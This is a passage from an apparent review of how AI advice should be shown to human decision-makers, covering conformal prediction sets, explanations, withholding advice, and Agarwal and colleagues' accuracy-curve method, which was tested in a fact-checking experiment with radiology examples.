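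The complementary algorithm also creates a safety problem because it recommends rejecting type-E engineers, all of whom are good, and relies on the person to overrule it. A tired or deferential person might accept the recommendation. A hospital that knowingly gave radiologists wrong advice on easy films, expecting them to ignore it, would have trouble defending itself if a patient were harmed. Giving no advice on those films would be safer if the system could recognize them. The algorithm in the experiment could not identify type-E engineers because it was not given the role.

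### A short list of possible answers

When there are many possible answers, the AI can narrow them to a few and let the person choose. The usual method is *conformal prediction*, which uses past cases to decide how long each list, or *prediction set*, has to be.

Suppose a hospital has nine past films with known diagnoses, and wants its lists to include the correct diagnosis at least 80% of the time. It looks up the probability that the AI gave to the correct diagnosis on each film:

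95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30%, 10%.

The method adds one to the number of films, takes 80% of the result to get eight, and uses the eighth-highest probability, 30%, as the cutoff. From then on, each list includes every diagnosis to which the AI gives at least 30%. If the AI gives a new film 45% for pneumonia, 35% for fluid, 15% for a collapsed lung and 5% for something else, the radiologist sees pneumonia and fluid. If it gives 90% for pneumonia, she sees only pneumonia.

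The 80% guarantee holds even if the AI isn't calibrated, as long as the new films resemble the old ones. It is also an average over all films and all the sets of past films the hospital might have used. The lists could therefore include the right diagnosis on almost every easy film but miss it on half of the hard ones. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that clinicians and regulators may overlook how much the guarantee depends on repeated recalibration or a large set of past cases.

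Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, asked whether people should be free to choose an answer that isn't on the AI's list. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people sorting distorted photographs into 16 categories. The AI alone was right 84.8% of the time and people alone 76.0%. Some participants had to choose from the list, while others could also pick "Other" and name any category. Those who had to choose from the list were more accurate at every competitive cutoff. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) later reported, in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, that people who could choose freely missed a right answer that was on the list more often than they gave one that wasn't.

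Choosing the cutoff involves a trade-off. A shorter list makes it easier to pick an answer but omits the right one more often, and a person who must choose from the list is then certain to be wrong. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found the best cutoff by trial, without a model of how people choose. To reduce the number of trials, they assumed that someone who picks the right answer from a long list would also pick it from any shorter list that still contained it, so each answer provides evidence about many cutoffs. Nobody can check this assumption directly, but people were more accurate with shorter lists that included the right answer, except on very easy images.

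A compulsory list also prevents people from overruling the AI in broken-leg cases. The volunteers sorting photographs had no decisive facts that the AI lacked, but a radiologist who knows the patient's history might. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, count a case as harmful if the person would have been right alone but is wrong with the list. Their method keeps the rate of such cases below a limit that the designer chooses. Using data from two human studies, they found that reducing harm also lowers average accuracy.

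Conformal lists are not always the best, because the method doesn't account for which answers people confuse. De Toni and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, to which a calibrated AI gives 40%, 35% and 25%. When the first answer is correct, the expert picks among the three at random. When either of the others is correct, she picks it 60% of the time and the first one 40% of the time. With all three on the list, she is right 49% of the time (0.40 × ⅓ + 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.6). If the list omits the AI's top answer, she is right whenever either of the other two is correct, which is 60% of the time. Finding the best list is computationally intractable in general, but a simple procedure that adds one answer at a time did better than conformal lists in simulations. However, few hospitals would hide the most likely diagnosis, since every patient who had it would then be misdiagnosed.

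Conformal lists have a modest advantage over simpler lists. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) compared them with the AI's single best answer and with fixed-length lists in a large online experiment. On easy images, the conformal lists were no better and sometimes worse. They had some advantage on images unlike the AI's training data, especially when the lists were short.

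The deeper problem, according to Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, is that the guarantee has no clear connection to what the decision-maker wants. A radiologist needs to know whether to treat, and a list that includes the correct answer 80% of the time doesn't settle that. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also finds that the methods' practical impact has lagged behind their technical progress, and suggests controlling the errors in the final decisions instead. But it cites theoretical work showing that prediction sets suit people who mainly want to avoid bad outcomes.

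Lists can also help with a series of linked decisions. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a game about fighting a wildfire. At each step, the player chose one burning square on a map to put out. The system offered only the squares whose AI scores were close to the highest, and a setting between 0 and 1 controlled how close. Near 0 the AI in effect made the choice, and at 1 the player could pick any burning square. Across 1,600 players, the best setting was around 0.1, which produced scores 29.65% higher than those of people playing alone and 2.31% higher than those of the AI alone.

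The settings range from the AI alone to the person alone, so the best one can't be worse on average than either. This is a strength of the approach, but a short list can be close to automation. When the list has one item, the radiologist's only task is to confirm it. Since the researchers tried dozens of settings and reported the best, the 2.31% is probably somewhat too high. They also note that they tested only one toy game.

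### Explanations

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021), whose law-school test appeared in an earlier section, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Early experiments had seemed to show that explanations improve people's decisions. The paper points out that these gains came from tasks where the AI alone did better than the team, so anything that made people accept more advice would have raised their accuracy. Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by using an AI that was about as accurate as the people it advised.

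*In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help when they let people check the AI's answer, and that most explanations don't allow this. If an AI highlights part of an X-ray, the radiologist learns where to look, but she still has to judge what the highlighted area shows. If it reports that the patient had a lung removed and points to the surgeon's note, she can confirm this in seconds. An explanation that only describes how the model reached its answer can sound convincing even if the answer is wrong.

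In an experiment consistent with this account, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that supporting explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether correct or incorrect (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. Readers can check sources, and they can spot an inconsistency as a warning sign without outside knowledge. Language models write fluent explanations for almost any answer, so a hospital should judge an explanation by what a radiologist could verify with it in the time she has, rather than by whether she finds it helpful.

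### Showing nothing, or showing it later

Withholding advice can improve decisions by making people think for themselves. In the hiring experiment, removing the predictive algorithm's poor recommendations for types B and C raised accuracy from 76.2% to 78.8%. Removing the complementary algorithm's good recommendations for the same types brought no gain. McLaughlin and Spiess also cite work by Noti and Chen in which withholding some advice made people rely more on the advice they did get.

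Some people may do best without AI. In the loan experiment, 35 of the 149 specialists chose to work without it when given the option. Among the specialists who had scored highest in the condition without AI, 57% made this choice. But each condition had only ten decisions, so a person's best condition is partly luck. People who dislike AI advice may also use it badly when they are required to use it.

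A milder option is to delay the advice until the person has formed a view. This keeps her opinion separate from the AI's and prevents her from skipping the work. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such measures, which they called *cognitive forcing*. Participants made nutrition decisions about pictures of meals, and either had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, had to wait for it, or saw it only if they asked. With all three, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation from the start. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

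Later evidence on the order of advice is mixed. In the re-arrest task described earlier, predicting first improved how often people followed the AI, but not their choice of when to follow it. Dreyfuss and Hoong randomized the order in the loan experiment and found no systematic effect on decisions or final beliefs. But only about 10% of cases showed the AI's signal first, so they could have missed a small effect.

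Asking for the person's view first is a remedy for over-reliance, but many experts rely on AI too little. The knee radiologists gave their own diagnosis first and usually kept it even when they were wrong and the AI was right. Making them commit more firmly to that diagnosis would hardly have helped. Asking first also doesn't save the radiologist any time.

### When partial information is enough

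Partial information is enough when the display distinguishes between cases that call for different decisions. The AI can show the same message for two assessments if, whatever else the person might know about the case, the right decision would be the same under both.

Suppose treatment is right when disease is more likely than not. The radiologist's own reading, which is independent of the AI's evidence, either doubles the odds of disease or halves them. If it doubles them, she should treat when the AI's assessment is above one third. If it halves them, she should treat only when the assessment is above two thirds. The hospital can therefore replace the exact probability with three messages and lose nothing:

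- Below one third, don't treat.
- Above two thirds, treat.
- In between, go by your own reading.

If the radiologist has nothing to add, as in the loan experiment, a single cutoff at 50% is enough. The display needs more messages if her evidence comes in more than two strengths, because each strength has its own cutoff, or if the right threshold for treatment differs between patients. An expert with detailed private information and varied patients therefore needs something close to the exact number. A list of two diagnoses is enough if it includes the right one and she can tell the two apart.

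The rule concerns what an ideal reader could do with a display, and real readers may do much worse. The exact score in the loan experiment distinguished all the cases that had to be told apart, but it barely helped. In the hiring experiment, a rational participant using the complementary algorithm with gaps would have made only one mistake in 25 decisions, but real participants made about five. A hospital can use the rule to reject displays that hide a distinction its radiologists need. To choose among the remaining displays, it has to measure how accurately the radiologists decide with each one.

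## Deriving a design from one measured curve

A hospital can't test every possible design on its radiologists. If it sorts the AI's assessments into ten levels, there are 1,024 ways to choose which levels the AI handles alone, and the choice of display adds more. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal and colleagues, August 2026 version) offers a shortcut. The hospital measures how often its radiologists are right at each level when they see the AI's exact assessment. From that one curve, it can calculate how accurate other combinations of automation and display would be.

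The hospital could instead predict radiologists' behavior from a full model of how they form beliefs and decide how hard to look. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this would require stronger assumptions and probably the same data.

### The accuracy curve and its main assumption

On the accuracy curve V(x), a value of 0.75 at x = 0.7 means that radiologists are right on three quarters of the films for which they see "70%". The figure reflects everything that goes into the decision, including the radiologist's own reading, her trust in the AI and her effort.

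The method assumes that, after any message from the AI, the person's chance of being right depends only on the probability of disease that the message implies (the paper's Assumption 1).

This means that neither the wording of a message nor the mix of films behind it can affect how well a radiologist does. The messages "70%" and "probably diseased" must work equally well if 70% of the films that carry each one show disease. A radiologist who learns that the AI gives a film a 70% chance of disease must do exactly as well as one who learns only that the AI gives it either 50% or 90%, with equal chances.

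The assumption lets the hospital predict how accurate radiologists will be under designs it has never tried. Suppose it is considering a display that shows only "above 50%", and 80% of the films above that threshold show disease. The assumption implies that radiologists will be right on those films with probability V(0.8), which the hospital has already measured.

### From the curve to a design

The hospital starts by calibrating the AI. It groups past films by the AI's raw score and replaces each score with the share of films in the group that showed disease. If 60 of 100 films with raw scores near 0.8 showed disease, the calibrated assessment for that group is 60%. The hospital needs to repeat the calibration from time to time as its patients change.

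It then shows radiologists the calibrated assessments on films with known diagnoses, records how often the radiologists are right at each level, and draws a smooth curve through the results. Existing records are enough if radiologists saw the exact assessments and the true diagnoses later became known.

Finally, it compares the curve with the accuracy of the AI alone. The AI reports disease when x is above one half and clears the film when x is below one half, so its probability of being right is the larger of x and 1−x. The hospital automates the films where V(x) is lower than that probability and delegates the rest. Here is an invented example with three equally common assessments.

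| AI's assessment | Share of films | Radiologist who sees it, V(x) | AI alone | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | one third | 80% | 90% | automate |
| 50% | one third | 62% | 50% | delegate |
| 90% | one third | 82% | 90% | automate |

Radiologists who read every film and see every assessment are right 74.7% of the time, and the AI alone is right 76.7% of the time. The mixed policy, which automates the first and last groups and delegates the middle one, is right 80.7% of the time. Radiologists who see no assessments know only that half of all films show disease, so their predicted accuracy is V(0.5), or 62%.

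The method would never recommend automation for a perfectly rational radiologist, since she always does at least as well as the AI alone. In the example, automation helps because radiologists override the AI's confident assessments too often.

Disclosure doesn't improve the mixed policy here, because the AI gives every delegated film the same 50%, and a radiologist who knows the hospital's rule can already infer that figure.

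Showing radiologists the AI's assessments can matter when those assessments differ across the delegated films. Suppose half of the middle group has an assessment of 35% and half has 65%, and radiologists who see either number are right 66% of the time. Delegating these films gives an overall accuracy of 82.0% if radiologists see the assessments and 80.7% if they don't, because they then know only that the average is 50%.

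But a hospital that doesn't show assessments can also change which films it delegates. If it automates the 35% films, its radiologists know that every film they receive has an assessment of 65%, and overall accuracy is 81.8%. They learn almost everything from the choice of films that they would have learned from the display. To measure the value of disclosure, a hospital should therefore compare the best designs with and without it, instead of just switching the display off. Standard learning to defer doesn't account for this effect because it treats the person's accuracy as fixed.

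The curve describes the radiologists, so the hospital can reuse it when it buys a better AI. Suppose a new model gives 5% or 95% on nine tenths of films and 50% on the rest, and radiologists still do worse than the AI on those nine tenths. The AI alone would be right 90.5% of the time and the mixed policy 91.7%, so the radiologists' contribution would fall from 4 percentage points to 1.2. Reusing the curve requires Assumption 1 to hold across AI systems as well as across displays. It may not, because films that a better model still puts at 50% could be harder for people than the old model's 50% films were.

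### When to hide detail

So far the hospital has shown either the exact assessment or nothing. To consider every display in between, it needs to know how a display can change the probabilities radiologists see. Suppose it tells them only whether the assessment is above or below 60%. In the three-group example, "below 60%" covers the 10% and 50% films, 30% of which show disease. Radiologists now see two thirds of films at 30% and one third at 90%, instead of three equal groups at 10%, 50% and 90%. The average is still 50%, but the values are closer together.

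Statisticians call the new distribution a *mean-preserving contraction* of the old one. It results from replacing some of the AI's assessments with their average. According to Kolotilin's *Optimal information disclosure* (2018), a sender can produce any distribution of this kind and no others. The hospital can't honestly make every film look like a 90% film, for example, because the average has to stay at 50%.

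This turns the choice of design into a calculation. Let F be the distribution of the AI's actual assessments, and let G be the distribution of the probabilities that its messages imply. For each probability x, the hospital can either delegate or automate, so the best accuracy available is

W(x) = max{V(x), x, 1−x}.

The highest accuracy that any design can reach is then

max ∫ W(x) dG(x), over all G that are mean-preserving contractions of F.

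The integral is the average of W over all films. If a person has to make every decision, V takes the place of W.

The answer depends on whether the curve is *convex*, meaning that it never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. The height of the line gives radiologists' average accuracy when they can tell two groups of films apart, and the height of the curve gives their accuracy when the display merges the groups. In the example, radiologists who see the assessments are right on 81% of the films assessed at 10% or 90%, but would be right on only 62% if the display merged the two groups.

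If V is convex, merging never helps, and the hospital should show the exact assessment on every film it delegates. This remains true when automation is possible, because the highest of several convex curves is also convex.

Merging probabilities into one message is harmless where the curve is straight. In the previous section, three messages were as good as the exact probability for a radiologist whose own reading either doubled or halved the odds of disease. Her curve has three straight pieces, one for each message. It falls from 100% to two thirds as x rises to one third, stays flat until x reaches two thirds, and then rises back to 100%.

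The curve may not be convex if people stop making an effort once the AI's confidence is high enough. Suppose a radiologist is right 80% of the time when she reads a film carefully, but does so only if it will raise her accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. She therefore reads carefully when the AI's confidence is below 70% and otherwise follows its answer. Suppose also that the AI's confidence is 60% on half the films and 72% on the other half. If she sees the confidence for each film, she is right on 80% of the first group and 72% of the second, or 76% overall. If she learns only that the average is 66%, she reads all the films carefully and is right on 80%. Automation can't achieve this, since the AI is right on only 72% of the films she doesn't read carefully. Agarwal and colleagues cite Dell'Acqua's experiment on recruiters, in which a less precise AI signal led to better decisions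 because people worked harder.

The result depends on careful reading being all or nothing. Chen and colleagues prove that no AI signal can lower the average quality of a rational person's decisions exactly when convexity holds. Their guarantee for problems with two possible states assumes that the person can gather a little evidence with correspondingly little effort. The problem is therefore a greater concern for a hospital if checking a film takes a large fixed effort, such as opening another system to find the patient's history.

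Another kind of non-convex curve arises when people discount very confident assessments. Suppose radiologists are right on 78% of films when the AI reports 80% confidence, and on 82% when it reports either 90% or 100%. If the 80% and 100% films are equally common, radiologists who see the exact numbers will be right 80% of the time, while those who see "90%" for every film will be right 82% of the time. But the AI alone would be right on 90% of these films, so hiding the exact numbers makes sense here only if a person has to make the decision.

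### Why bias and reduced effort are allowed

Assumption 1 does not require people to reason well. A radiologist's chance of being right after a message that implies probability x is

x × (chance that she reports disease when it is present) + (1−x) × (chance that she clears the film when it is absent).

Both chances may change with x. The assumption holds if they don't depend on anything else about the message. That is the case when x alone determines how she uses the message and how good her own evidence is.

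If she gives the AI too little weight and treats odds of 9 to 1 as 3 to 1, this lowers V(0.9), but it affects every message that implies 90% in the same way. If she spends less time on a film because the AI seems sure, her own evidence gets worse, but again by an amount that depends only on x. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the assumption still holds when she reduces her effort this way, provided that she has correct beliefs and weighs accuracy against effort, and that the message affects the quality of her evidence, at a given level of effort, only through x. The measured curve already includes the losses from both problems, so the hospital doesn't need to know which of them caused the losses.

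The assumption excludes some other effects of a new design. In the example, the hospital measured V(0.5) while difficult films were scattered among easy ones. Under the mixed policy, radiologists see only the difficult films, and the method predicts that they will still be right on 62%. The prediction accounts for what they infer from receiving such films, but not for fatigue or practice, so the hospital still needs a small-scale trial.

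### When the person and the AI share evidence

The assumption typically fails when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. Agarwal and colleagues give an extreme example, in which the person's own assessment always equals the AI's. Two different messages can both imply 50%. One means that the AI's assessment is exactly 50%, so the person is also at 50% and is right half the time. The other means that the AI is completely sure but doesn't reveal which answer it favors. The person is then completely sure of the same answer from her own evidence, and is always right. Her accuracy at x = 0.5 is 50% with the first message and 100% with the second, so no single curve can describe it.

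A milder version is likely in radiology, because films that are easy for the AI are often easy for people. If radiologists without AI are right on 75% of the films that the AI puts at 10% or 90%, and on 62% of the films it puts at 50%, their overall accuracy is 70.7%. The curve predicts 62%, because it treats every film as equally hard as the uncertain ones. The method then underestimates accuracy for designs that show little or nothing.

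A hospital can look for this problem in its old records by running the AI on films that radiologists read without it. If the radiologists' evidence is independent of the AI's, given the true diagnosis, their accuracy plotted against the AI's assessment should form a straight line. Accuracies of 75%, 62% and 75% don't fit a straight line because they fall and then rise.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore offer a weaker condition, Assumption 1′. It still rules out effects of wording, but it allows accuracy to depend on the whole mix of assessments behind a message. The weaker condition is more realistic, but it makes the best design much harder to find because the hospital would need a measurement for every possible mix instead of one curve.

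Some designs involve no mixes. If the hospital either automates a film or shows the AI's exact assessment, it has already measured everything it needs, and the prediction of 80.7% for the mixed policy stands. The hospital can't tell from the curve whether a coarser display would do better. Agarwal and colleagues show that none would if replacing a mixed message with the exact assessments never lowers average accuracy, which is a broader form of convexity. The best design is then the same as before. The milder example fits this condition, since radiologists are right 70.7% of the time with no assessments and 74.7% with all of them.

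Amin and colleagues object that Assumption 1 typically fails when the person's evidence and the AI's are dependent, which they call "a key case of interest". Kong and colleagues raise the same objection about yes-or-no tasks. The objection is serious because correlation neglect can make people decide worse with the AI than without it, and then the broader convexity condition fails too.

Suppose radiologists without AI are right on 83% of the confident films instead of 75%. Their overall accuracy is then 76%, compared with 74.7% when they see the assessments. The measured curve hasn't changed and still looks convex, so a hospital relying on it would conclude that disclosure raises accuracy by 12.7 points, when it actually lowers it by 1.3. If automation is allowed, the mixed policy is still better than either, at 80.7%. But if a radiologist has to decide every film, a hospital relying on the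 curve would choose the wrong display. The hospital could avoid this mistake by also measuring the accuracy of a group of radiologists who work without the AI.

The August 2026 paper responds to the concern without naming Amin and colleagues. It accepts that general dependence usually violates Assumption 1, and leaves for future research the cases where people need to know more about the AI's evidence. Its main defense is that in the fact-checking experiment, the method's predictions came close to the measured results even though people's evidence was not independent of the AI's.

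That defense is convincing for tasks like fact-checking, but less so for radiology. The correlation between people's unaided assessments and the AI's was only 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. Kong and colleagues' preferred method also gave a small estimate of overlap among online workers answering test questions. A radiologist and a model looking at the same film probably overlap much more. For the X-ray hospital, the curve is a good basis for deciding which films to automate, but any display that merges assessments needs its own test.

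### Other goals and remaining limits

The curve can measure average harm at each assessment instead of accuracy, and this can reverse the design. Suppose a hospital considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm. Of 100 films that the AI assesses at a 10% chance of disease, ten show disease. If the AI clears them all, its ten misses do 100 units of harm. If it flags them all, its 90 false alarms do 90. If radiologists would make two misses and 18 false alarms on the same films, their errors would do 38 units of harm. The hospital should then delegate these films to the radiologists, even though they would make 20 errors and the AI would make only ten by clearing them all.

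The best display also depends on the goal. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a yes-or-no signal dividing the assessments near 50% would be best if the aim were to get their participants to agree with the AI.

The main version of the method covers only questions with two possible answers. It can be extended to more, but the hospital must then measure accuracy for every combination of probabilities. In steps of ten percentage points, a yes-or-no question has 11 possible assessments, and a choice among four diagnoses has 286. Having more possible answers also makes reduced effort a greater threat. With two answers, AI advice can only make a person more or less sure of one of them. The guarantee that Chen and colleagues prove for two possible states fails with three, because advice can then end an investigation that would have improved the decision, as in their treatment example. If the task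 is to identify the state itself and some states matter more than others, advice is still safe with three states under a standard measure of information costs, but with four it can do harm by drawing the person's attention away from the distinctions that matter most.

The method covers only designs in which the AI gives information to the person, not those in which the radiologist also reports her own assessment and the system combines it with the AI's. If she thought such a system gave her assessment too little weight, she might report 95% when she believed 80%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that collecting people's assessments would have added almost nothing in their experiment, but it could add more where people know more that the AI doesn't.

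The messages also have to be honest. If radiologists give the AI too little weight, a hospital might be tempted to show 99% when the calibrated assessment is 80%. That could work until radiologists learned that "99%" covers many weaker cases. They would then discount it, and they could no longer tell those cases from the ones where the AI was almost certain.

*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that removes two of these restrictions. The method chooses which cases go to a person, how to present the AI's output, and how to combine the person's answer with the AI's. It accounts for people responding differently to different presentations of the same assessment, and it can adapt to a change in the cost of a specialist's time without retraining. But it needs data on how people respond to the presentations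 it might choose, while the curve needs such data for only one presentation.

The method of Agarwal and colleagues also doesn't help a hospital decide how to pay or train its radiologists, because the curve reflects their present incentives and habits. Paying for careful reading might raise V most where the AI is confident and radiologists now look least, and training might teach them when to trust the AI. After either change, the hospital would have to measure the curve again, and might find that it should delegate some of the films it had automated.

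## Testing the method on fact-checkers

Agarwal and colleagues tested their method in 2024 with a two-stage online experiment on fact-checking. In the first stage, they measured one group's accuracy curve. They then used the curve to predict how accurate a second group would be under five designs, four of which they had not yet tried. They ran all five with the second group.

### The task

The participants were US adults from the survey platform Prolific, 1,501 in July 2024 and another 2,000 that September. In the first stage, participants saw each statement with the AI's probability that it was true and a link to a Google search on its subject. They then set a slider to their own probability, and anything above 50% counted as "true". After each statement, they learned the correct answer. After five practice statements, participants checked 30 statements each in the first stage and 40 in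 the second.

The statements came from *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a database of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia passages and tables and other annotators checked against Wikipedia. One claim names the screenwriter of the film *Red Sundown* and lists the pen names of the author whose story the film was based on. Agarwal and colleagues removed claims that annotators could not settle using Wikipedia and a much larger number with possible spelling or grammar mistakes, which left 41,969 of 78,982. Of these, 65.4% were true, which is the accuracy someone would get by answering "true" every time.

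The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, and it had no web access. The researchers asked it whether each statement was true or false, compared the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false", and calibrated the result against the known answers. By itself, the AI was right 73.3% of the time.

Participants knew what share of the statements were true and that the AI's probabilities were calibrated, and they answered questions that checked their understanding. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of winning another $20. A rational participant therefore had enough information to use the AI well, so the experiment avoids the main fault that Hullman and colleagues found in earlier studies.

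Before the first stage, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*) set out a plan to compare four designs. Between the stages, in an amendment dated August 20, they fixed the cutoffs for each design and added a fifth design, a three-level signal, to make the test harder. So they could not have picked the designs after seeing how the second group performed.

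### The measured curve

With the AI's assessment on the screen, people in the first stage were right 73.5% of the time, about as often as if they had copied the AI. When the AI's assessment was 50%, which is no better than a coin toss, they were right 62% of the time. But when it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy it.

The curve was roughly convex, and a statistical test did not reject convexity (p = 0.96). The recommended design was therefore to show people the AI's exact assessment for every statement they had to decide, and to automate the rest.

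People also worked less when the AI's confidence was high. They spent about 40% less time on a statement the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%. But the drop was too small to justify hiding any detail. In the second stage, showing people the AI's assessments reduced their time and their use of outside sources by roughly a tenth. The researchers estimate that this barely affected the quality of people's own evidence overall, except on statements the AI rated below 25%, where that evidence would have given the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often.

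### Five designs, predicted and measured

Each person in the second stage checked eight statements under each design, in random order. In the two designs with automation, the AI decided the statements it was confident about. In the design that showed people the AI's assessments, they received the statements it rated between 33% and 69%. In the other, they received those rated between 40% and 67% and knew only that 57% of them were true.

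In the other three designs, people made every decision. Depending on the design, they saw the exact assessment, one of three values (24%, 57% or 81%), or only the overall share of true statements. The table compares measured accuracy with predictions from the first group's curve and from a second curve, which the researchers estimated from the statements where the second group saw exact assessments.

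| Design | Predicted, first curve | Predicted, second curve | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, exact assessment shown on the rest | 75.1% | 74.8% | 74.9% |
| Automation, no assessment shown on the rest | 74.8% | 74.4% | 74.7% |
| No automation, three-level signal | 73.2% | 72.0% | 72.5% |
| No automation, exact assessment | 73.5% | – | 72.3% |
| No automation, no AI | 67.3% | 66.9% | 68.9% |

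Automation with disclosure was the most accurate design, as predicted. It beat the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points, whereas people who saw the AI's exact assessment of every statement and made every decision themselves were a percentage point less accurate than the AI. The collaboration achieved synergy only when the AI decided the statements it was confident about.

Almost all the benefit came from dividing the statements well between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's assessment of the statements left to them added only 0.2 points to overall accuracy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The curve is nearly flat in that range, so it hardly matters whether a person sees 40% or 60%.

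When people had to decide every case themselves, AI help added 3.5 points, and the three-level signal did as well as the exact assessment. Among people who saw these designs first, the three-level signal did better (74.3% versus 72.1%), but with only about 400 people in each group, this difference may also be due to chance. The researchers call this design "Stoplight", but participants saw percentages, not colors or words, so the experiment did not test the part of Assumption 1 that rules out effects of wording.

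Other evidence suggests that presentation matters a little. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults a chatbot's answer with different signs of its confidence. People had a slightly better impression of the chatbot when a "high" or "low" confidence rating appeared as a plain label than in a more prominent bubble. The study measured impressions and trust, but not decisions.

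The three-level signal also allowed a more detailed test than the averages in the table. The first curve predicted that people who saw "24%" would be right 73% of the time and those who saw "81%" would be right 79% of the time. Their actual accuracy was 73% and 78%. A calculation that treats people's accuracy as fixed and estimates it from answers given without AI would have predicted 61% and 74%. This comparison somewhat favors the new method, because a designer who planned to show people a signal would be unlikely to rely on records of people who saw none.

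The close match in the two automation rows is also less impressive than it looks. People never saw the automated statements, so the researchers used the AI's known accuracy for those statements in both the prediction and the result. Only the predictions for the remaining statements could have been wrong.

### What the designs cost in time

Automation also reduced the time people spent per statement. They averaged 44.6 seconds when they decided every statement with the exact assessment, 20.0 seconds under automation with disclosure, and 16.0 seconds under automation without disclosure, counting automated statements as zero. Per 1,000 statements, the most accurate design took about five and a half hours of human work and resulted in about 16 fewer errors than leaving everything to the AI, or about 21 minutes of work per error avoided.

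Disclosure added another four seconds per statement, mainly because people received a wider range of statements. Over 1,000 statements, that is more than an hour of extra work to avoid perhaps two errors. An organization that pays its fact-checkers by the hour might reasonably prefer the second-best design.

### Where the predictions missed

Two of the first curve's predictions were clearly off. The first was the accuracy of people who saw every exact assessment, which was 73.5% in the first stage but 72.3% in the second, although the display was the same. The second group worked faster, checked more statements and switched between designs, and any of these could have lowered its accuracy. As a result, the first curve also underestimated the gain from automation, predicting 1.7 points when the gain was 2.6. The second curve predicted 2.5. These errors are not evidence against Assumption 1,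 but they show that even a well-measured curve may not describe the next group exactly.

The other miss does count against Assumption 1. People without AI were right 68.9% of the time, about two points more often than either curve predicted. As suggested for X-rays in the previous section, this is probably because the AI's easy cases are somewhat easier for people too, which the curve does not allow for. People without AI did slightly worse than their average on statements that the AI rated at 65%, the overall share of true statements.

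The error is small compared with the total number of answers but large compared with the benefit of AI help. Based on the two curves, showing people the exact assessment should have added 6.2 or 5.5 points, depending on the curve, but it added only 3.5. An organization using either prediction to decide whether to pay for an AI tool would have overestimated the tool's value by more than half. It would still have chosen the right design, because showing the assessment was better than withholding it.

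The registered plan also included a second main outcome, the average distance between the stated probability and the truth. This distance was 33.8 points when people saw every exact assessment. The best design reduced it only to 33.2, and automation without disclosure brought no improvement.

The measure probably explains much of this, because it rewards overconfidence. Suppose 80% of a set of statements are true. Someone who gives each one an 80% probability of being true is off by 32 points on average (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80), while someone who says 100% every time is off by only 20. The AI's calibrated probabilities therefore look worse than people's overconfident ones. For an organization that has to label each statement true or false, the share of correct labels is a better measure.

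### Trusting oneself too much

To see how much people could have gained by using the AI better, Agarwal and colleagues calculated the accuracy of the best possible formula for combining each person's stated probability with the AI's. It reached 75.3%, compared with 74.9% for the best tested design, so collecting people's opinions and merging them with the AI's would have added almost nothing. However, people gave these opinions after seeing the AI's assessment and may have looked less hard because of it.

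People who saw every assessment had all the information used in the formula but were right only 73.3% of the time across both stages. By this measure, at least 7.7% of their errors came from combining the evidence badly.

A person can give an AI too little influence by trusting its evidence too little, which the researchers call AI neglect, or by trusting her own too much. An example with their estimates shows the difference. Suppose true and false statements are equally common. A participant's own search gives odds of 4 to 1 that a statement is false, and the AI's independent evidence alone gives odds of 6 to 1 that it is true. The combined odds are 6 to 4 that the statement is true, so she should answer "true".

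In a simple version of the researchers' model, people raise the odds from their own evidence to the power 1.6 and the AI's odds to the power 0.8, when both powers should be 1. The participant therefore treats her own evidence as about 9 to 1 for "false" and the AI's as about 4 to 1 for "true", and wrongly answers "false". If she learned to weigh only the AI's evidence correctly, the odds would still favor "false" by about 9 to 6. If she instead learned to weigh only her own correctly, they would favor "true" by about 4.2 to 4.

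To separate the two biases, the researchers first looked at the statements people had checked without AI. For each slider setting, they calculated the share of statements that were true, which shows how strong people's own evidence was. Then, for people who saw the AI's exact assessment, they compared the distribution of answers with the distribution of evidence those people should have had, given their effort. They assumed that stronger evidence always leads to a higher answer, so the highest tenth of answers came from the strongest tenth of evidence. This let them work out how people combined their own evidence with the AI's assessment, and compare that with the best way to combine them.

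Correcting overconfidence alone would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, correcting AI neglect alone by 0.1 points, and correcting both by 2.2 points. The professional radiologists in the earlier experiment, by contrast, distrusted the AI but did not overrate themselves.

This part of the analysis was not pre-registered, and it depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way and that three measures of effort capture every effect of the AI on what people find out for themselves. But a simpler check also points to overconfidence. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that people called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false.

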